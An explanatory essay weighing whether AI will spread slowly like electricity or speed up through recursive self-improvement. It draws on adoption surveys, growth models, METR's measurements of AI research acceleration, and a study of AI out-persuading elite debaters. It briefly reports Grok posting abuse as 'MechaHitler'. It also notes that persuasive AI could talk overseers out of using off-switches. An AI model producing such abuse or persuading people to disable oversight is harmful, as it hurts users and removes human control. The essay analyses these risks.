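Limits on invention matter least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they think AI's effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. They do suspect that the field is too attached to one design, as it was when it neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models, for decades.

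Innovation is slow because AI can pass a test more easily than it can do a job. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, which rewards remembering the law and has right answers. But lawyers spend much of their time on work such as preparing court filings, and good lawyers disagree about how best to do it. Without agreed answers, it is hard to build a product that does this work or to tell whether it succeeds. Firms also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn by trial and error in each industry.

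A product that works in testing can still fail in use. Epic, which makes hospital software, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which comes too late to warn the doctor. Failures like this give institutions good reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

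Diffusion can stall even when everyone sees that delay is harmful. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

### Why electric factories took 40 years

In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the power driving factory machinery in about 1900, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990). They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

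*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains the delay. Owners had steam-powered factories that still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Many added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines, and left the rest of the factory much as it was. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914, as large regional power companies took over from generators in individual factories.

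In the 1920s, firms built new factories and gave each machine its own electric motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so engineers could arrange them on one floor in the order of the work. Buildings could be lighter because they did not have to hold up the shafts, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. These changes let factories produce more with the same labour and equipment. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, judges that this gain mattered more than the energy saved.

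For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. This boom began only after electricity already supplied half of factory power. If AI follows the same course, the lack of a boom today is weak evidence of how large one might eventually be. Productivity growth also rose abruptly, so a technology can spread slowly and still surprise people.

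David and Wright credit expensive labour as well as electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages relative to prices were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour well.

The forty years that electricity took is therefore not a fixed delay for every general-purpose technology. A law firm can use a chatbot without rebuilding its office, so AI avoids one of the main causes of electricity's delay. But factories gained most from electric motors when owners reorganised work around them, and firms will probably have to do something similar with AI. It seems reasonable to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it is hard to say how much faster.

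### The case that AI spreads differently

Scott Alexander, a doctor who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. In the AI Futures Project's reply to them, he points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update in 2025, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owners withdrew it only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions, so fear of errors did not slow its adoption much.

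Alexander also argues that people now adopt AI without asking their institutions. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used it for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures combine serious uses with trivial ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but for some that meant transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably measured different things, and neither shows doctors handing decisions over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of asking for a second opinion because an unreliable tool can still catch a mistake.

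They also give less weight to fast early growth. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but people could try it immediately and for free, and two months is too short for anyone to reorganise their work. They look instead at how long people use AI and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

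Alexander doubts that the number of hours people spend using AI measures its importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a complete tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. When the United States announced new tariffs in April 2025, reporters noticed that popular chatbots recommended much the same formula. The government denied having used a chatbot, so the example only illustrates what could happen.

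Alexander also gives figures for governments and armies, which the AI Futures Project considers the most important adopters, along with AI laboratories. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025, earlier than *AI 2027* had predicted. He accepts that adoption is harder in industries that need robots and rebuilt factories.

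### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, traces how the question has changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Since then it has asked about AI used in any business function, which gives much higher figures, so the jump between the two versions is not evidence that AI use grew.

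Under the broader question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied. The bureau then replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the question to comply with a presidential order. The change made little difference, and the share was 25.0% at the start of November.

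If AI use keeps growing at the pace of that first year, half of American firms will use it by about the end of 2029. Electric motors took some 20 years to go from 5% to 50% of all factory power, but comparing the two overstates AI's relative speed, because a firm counts as an AI user if one employee drafted one advertisement with it.

The Census figure also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October, up from about 30% in February. AI use varies just as much by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in spring 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

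Other surveys give very different figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three from late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen thinks the figures differ mainly because large firms use AI most and employ most people.

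Weighting by employment closes only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure for AI use and the 78% from a survey of executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the bureau's figure this way and gets 32%. Allen suggests that the rest of the gap may arise because executives feel pressure to report AI use, while firms answering the Census think the question covers only substantial use.

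| Source | Period | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | Early October 2026 | US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, with firms weighted by employment | 32% |
| Allen | November 2025 | Labour force at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| Allen | November 2025 | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
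| Allen | November 2025 | Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12% |

Alexander is partly right that people do not wait for their institutions to adopt AI. The Census paper finds that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms use it in a business function. Some of these workers use it without their firm having formally adopted it. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI. But employers still have influence. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which compares Europe and the United States, finds that AI use is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage them to use it.

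Most of this use is shallow. Of the firms that use AI, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had all attended a Goldman Sachs training programme and are probably keener on AI than most, so both use and full integration are probably lower among small businesses overall.

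### Why wide use can have a small effect

Most people who use AI at work save only a little time. Researchers ask workers who used generative AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. The FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the saving at 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. In late 2025, the saving was 2.0% and 35% of workers used AI in a given week, so the average user saved nearly 6% of their time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, if workers' estimates are accurate.

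Even if workers turned every saved hour into extra output, the increase over that year would have raised output per hour by only about half a percent. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, also about half a percent a year.

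Those forecasts deserve some caution because firms have no record of accurately predicting what AI will do for them. They have, however, become good at predicting whether they will use it. TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, says that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% later did.

Speeding up one task also does not speed up the rest of the job. If a task takes up a share *s* of a job's time and AI does it *k* times faster, the whole job takes 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of its former time. If *s* is 20% and *k* is 10, the job takes 82% of its former time, so the worker gets 22% more done. If AI did the task instantly, the worker would get 25% more done. A far better model would therefore add little unless it could also take over other parts of the job.

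Narayanan and Kapoor think those other parts often cause the delay. Earlier software has already sped up much of the easy work, and regulation or other outside constraints hold up the rest. Competition can also use up the gains. If lawyers on both sides of a case draft documents twice as fast, they may send each other twice as many.

The AI Futures Project can accept this arithmetic and still expect a sudden change, because it expects *s* to grow. By definition, strong AGI could do almost all of a job, so the tasks left to people would no longer slow down the work.

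Employment has changed little so far for similar reasons. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that only 2% of firms report that AI reduced their workforce, and that 66% of users use it only to help people with tasks. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Yet Narayanan points to projections that the profession will grow for decades. But a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, have already lost many jobs.

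The 2% may understate AI's future effect on employment. Firms that use AI in more of their functions are more likely to report job cuts, so cuts could become more common as use deepens. A firm that stops hiring graduates may also report no cuts, even though young people looking for their first job are worse off. Executives expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expect it to add 0.5%.

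### What slow diffusion means for catastrophic risk

Slow adoption of AI reduces some dangers. Gradual disempowerment, for example, requires governments and firms to hand over a great deal of important work to AI, and they have handed over little so far. If adoption stays slow, investigators and regulators will have more time to learn from accidents, and workers will keep their bargaining power for longer.

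But a national average is a poor measure of a danger that one organisation could cause. An AI laboratory can use a new model on the day it is finished, and criminals can use AI to attack an industry without waiting for that industry to reorganise. The Census survey covers only businesses, not armies. Any of these actors could do great harm even if three-quarters of a country's firms do not use AI.

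Narayanan and Kapoor make their safety case separately from their argument that adoption is slow, so figures on office use neither support nor weaken it. Slow adoption can even increase the risk if it delays defenders. For example, hospitals might take years to start using AI to find flaws in their networks while attackers are already doing so.

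## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI laboratories face few of the barriers that slow AI's spread elsewhere. Their staff are skilled users and face little regulation. If they use a new model for AI research, it helps them build a better one, which helps more with the next. The AI Futures Project expects this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, to produce AI that can overcome obstacles outside the laboratory too, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. It therefore regards recursive self-improvement as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

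### How the loop works

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the system improving itself can be a whole organisation of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, not just one program rewriting its own code. The improvement is recursive if each round adds to the capacity for the next. AI could write most of a company's code without causing recursive improvement, if that code did little to make the next model better at research.

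In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, says he thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be responsible for the biggest advances in AI today. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Research based on interviews with AI researchers suggests that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster, and Davidson thinks AI capability could increase a thousandfold within a year.

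Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to play a gradually larger role in AI research, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but argues that a continuous process can still be dangerous, just as skiing down the continuous face of Mount Everest would be.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

Progress could still slow down even if AI did all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

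In Jones's model, the AI capability that researchers add each year is proportional to L^λ · A^(1−β), where *A* is existing capability and *L* is the amount of research effort. The exponent λ measures the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers yields only about 41% more progress, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of capability, which is proportional to L^λ · A^(−β).

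While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes c·A^(λ−β), where *c* is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling of capability takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. If λ−β is 0.2, that is about 13% less time, and if it is −0.2, about 15% more. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

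| λ−β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

In the first case, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite capability in less than eight years. Nothing real can grow like that, so something would have to stop the process earlier, but AI might become very powerful first.

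Nobody knows whether λ−β is positive. When growth is steady, λ divided by β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as a company needs less computing to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes λ and β equal and puts AI exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Other estimates have algorithmic efficiency growing by a factor of 2.5 to 10 a year, depending partly on what they count. If research effort still triples each year, these estimates put the ratio between about 0.8 and 2.1.

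### What a shortage of chips would do

The model so far assumes that research takes only thought, but researchers also test their ideas by training models, which takes many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the loop speeds up when research depends only on thought. But if experiments matter as much as thought and the company has a fixed number of chips, doubling the AI workforce adds only 41% to research effort. The exponent then falls from λ−β to λ/2−β, or −0.3, and each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. If extra thought were useless without extra chips, each doubling would take 74% longer than the last. The true slowdown is probably milder, since better algorithms also make some experiments need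 less computation. Cunningham and colleagues review one inconclusive attempt to measure how far researchers can substitute thought for experiments.

Slow experiments limit how short the doubling time can get. Suppose three months of the first 12-month doubling are spent waiting for results, and only the other nine months shrink by 13% each time. The tenth doubling then takes 5.6 months instead of 3.4, and no doubling can take less than three months. This limit rules out an explosion in the mathematical sense, but if capability doubled every three or four months, there would still be very little time to study one version before the next arrived.

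A company may also lack the chips to use what its AI discovers, because some algorithms help much more on large machines than on small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more chips. They also suggest that this may overstate the problem, because researchers expected ever larger machines and so had little reason to look for algorithms that would suit a fixed supply of chips.

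The world's AI computing capacity is currently growing by a factor of about 3.3 each year, and better models bring in money for more chips. This could make the feedback loop stronger than software improvements alone would. It also makes the loop depend on electricity, investors and the people who live near data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

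### Limits outside the system

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence. Chips and electricity are only some of the external limits that they think AI cannot remove by improving its own design. For example, researchers can only learn whether a drug works by giving it to patients and waiting. Societies also restrict experiments on people, and would presumably still do so if an AI proposed the experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that they have since found many more unsolved research problems than they had realised.

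The AI Futures Project replies that much of this apparent speed limit comes from inefficient learning. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If future AI can learn from as little data as people do, or less, it will need far less contact with the world. ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, and a more efficient AI might learn a great deal from them.

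Inefficient learning explains part of the delay with self-driving cars, although a teenager starts driving lessons with about sixteen years' experience of how things move. But more efficient learning helps only with information that already exists. For example, an AI cannot read the results of a five-year drug trial in the trial's second year, however well it learns.

Progress might therefore be very uneven. In mathematics and programming, computers can check answers easily, so a company can have AI generate problems, keep the solutions that pass and train the next model on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes this as the easiest stage of the loop and says AI is unlikely to learn as efficiently elsewhere without new methods. Cunningham and colleagues likewise consider a "narrow" acceleration, in tasks like these, more likely in the near term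 than a broad one. Reed (2026) observes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies have increasingly focused on coding and AI research in recent years, which would favour narrow acceleration.

Even a narrow acceleration can stall. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by half and no further. But an AI that excels only at AI research might discover how to learn from very few examples, and the gains would then spread beyond AI research. The AI Futures Project in effect expects such a discovery.

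Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, but they don't say how much self-improvement would count. Since AI already contributes to its own development, their concession is useful only if someone can measure how much it contributes and what difference that makes.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI's ability to work alone comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon of the best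 models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

A model with a 50% horizon of five hours still needs supervision on five-hour tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

METR is also running out of difficult tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, even after the January update, only 31 tasks take people at least eight hours, up from 14. By May, METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. The horizons therefore show rapid progress up to early 2026 but cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

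METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, which much research lacks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares METR's results with figures OpenAI published about its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, compared with three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. But the gap is large, and OpenAI's figures come from the kind of work the loop would have to automate.

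An 86% success rate on single tasks can also mean a much lower rate on long projects. If ten such tasks depend on one another and nobody corrects mistakes, all ten succeed only about 22% of the time. Agents can catch some of their own errors, so the real figure may be higher, but automated research would need chains of far more than ten tasks.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the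 work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude reached AL3 or higher in more than 90% of the work and AL5 in none.

That is a very large change for six months, but the measure is new and rough. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code, the people who review it became the bottleneck.

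In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Its definition allows for human direction, so it is compatible with a 15-minute horizon for unassisted work.

In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that AI can carry out research before it can reliably judge what counts as a good answer.

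### Whether progress has sped up

METR published the most direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic gave METR's researchers about 11 weeks' access to staff and internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Improvement was measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests into one scale.

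METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic's earlier estimates were short of a doubling, at least 1.5 times in its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

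According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

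Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but he does not list which. By his account, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

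Both camps had predicted in Asterisk that AI research would speed up before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". It is unclear whether a doubling counts as dramatic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. But Anthropic had human researchers and a growing supply of computing power throughout the year, so the doubling does not show that AI could keep speeding up AI research without them.

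### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating, with no growth in staff or chips, if one more point on the ECI raised research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached that threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

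To see how much each point adds, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. They put the benefit of AI to engineers at about zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fourfold with Opus 4.8, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff for the second figure. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well below the threshold.

The survey is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey of this sort gave little evidence about overall risk. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed to be about 12 times as productive, yet the company was improving its models only twice as fast. Both can be true only if most of the individual gain is wasted or not real. If the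 true gain over those 16 points was 1.5-fold, each point added only 2.6%, about a sixth of what a self-sustaining loop needs. Naam similarly thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

However, the 9% figure is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so AI probably added more at the end of the period than at the start. The researchers who find the loop too weak today think it is getting stronger, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. Their economic estimates, summarised in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, suggest that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find and that each advance takes more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics,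 where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years, largely through persistence.

### When AI might take over the research

Recent forecasts put automated AI research sooner than earlier ones did. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective compute, would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark and OpenAI have a commercial interest in being believed, but academics have made similar projections. A September 2026 paper by 22 researchers includes some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long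 research projects by mid-2028.

METR's November report led several forecasters to shorten their timelines again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He disagrees with the AI Futures Project, which thinks 2027 is more likely, and warns that some people are overreacting to one set of results.

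These dates depend heavily on how one extends a short trend. If AI research is speeding up, a small change in the assumed acceleration moves the date by years, and the evidence for acceleration covers only about twelve months at one company. The forecasters also predict different events. An AI that could do every research task might not meet the definition of strong AGI, and, as the growth model shows, its arrival would not guarantee that progress would keep accelerating.

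## Whether AI can far outdo people who use tools

If AI automates its own research, what it can do afterwards depends on how much the best human performance can be improved upon. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and programs now beat every champion, but no amount of thought will predict how a fair coin lands. Narayanan and Kapoor think many important tasks are more like predicting a coin toss than playing chess.

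### Intelligence and power

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is not well defined across species, let alone measurable on one scale. They reject the picture, often held by people who worry about superintelligence, of a line with animals low down, humans further along and a future AI far beyond them. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to modify one's environment.

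Human power has grown enormously while human biology has hardly changed. Modern people can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools than their distant ancestors, and compared with those ancestors they already look "superintelligent". Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool, so they compare AI with people who use it, and they see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

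They make an exception for tasks that depend on speed. A chess program calculates so fast that a human partner can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real-world tasks are like this. For those that are, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole system.

### The limit set by chance

Narayanan and Kapoor think that chance limits performance in many other tasks, and that trained people are already close to that limit. Forecasting illustrates such a limit. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if she loses. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster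 who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Now take a large number of events that each truly have a 70% chance of happening. If a forecaster gives every one of them the probability *f*, the average score in the long run is

0.7(1 − *f*)² + 0.3*f*² = 0.21 + (*f* − 0.7)².

The last term is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when *f* is 0.7. Narayanan and Kapoor call the other 0.21 irreducible error, and no forecaster can average less. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22, so perfect judgement would improve that score by only 0.01.

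However, the 0.21 assumes that nobody can learn anything more about the events. Suppose a better poll shows which half of them have a 90% chance and which half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who used it would average 0.17. The limit therefore depends on the information people can get as well as on chance. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Nobody knows where the limit lies for elections or wars.

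### Machines larger than a human

In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander answers the complaint about definitions by citing a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which applies the usual arguments against superintelligence to the claim that a machine could be larger than a human. In the parody, size is not well defined across species, since a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another, and a person standing on a train is in a sense larger than the train alone. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a human. Alexander thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

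The parody works well against the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. It does not address the claim about chance, because nothing limits size in the way that luck limits forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that the person on the train illustrates their point, since a driver controls all of the train's power, but this holds only while the driver is useful. In chess, by their own account, the human partner adds almost nothing, so the argument depends on how many other tasks are like chess.

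Alexander accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level, which keeps rising. Someone looking for the best forecasters would have chosen professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020. He adds that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for perfect forecasting.

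Narayanan and Kapoor respond in AI as Normal Technology that the argument about the savanna is irrelevant, because they never thought biology set the limit on what people can do. Human forecasting improves with better polls, training and tools, including AI, so progress in AI can improve the forecasts of both AI systems and the people who use them. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, does not benefit from huge amounts of computation, and that a trained team with fairly simple tools can extract almost all the useful information in the available data.

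This position is consistent, but it could make their view impossible to test. If people may use the best AI as a tool, they can always copy its answer and match its performance. The original essay avoids this problem by mentioning only "simple automated tools".

### Two testable predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events", particularly when the humans work in teams and use tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience in persuasion or poorly calibrated probabilities in forecasting.

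Persuasion matters most for safety, because auditors and off-switches are of little use if an AI can talk the people in charge out of using them. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

### AI against champion debaters

The largest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

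| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

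AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved.

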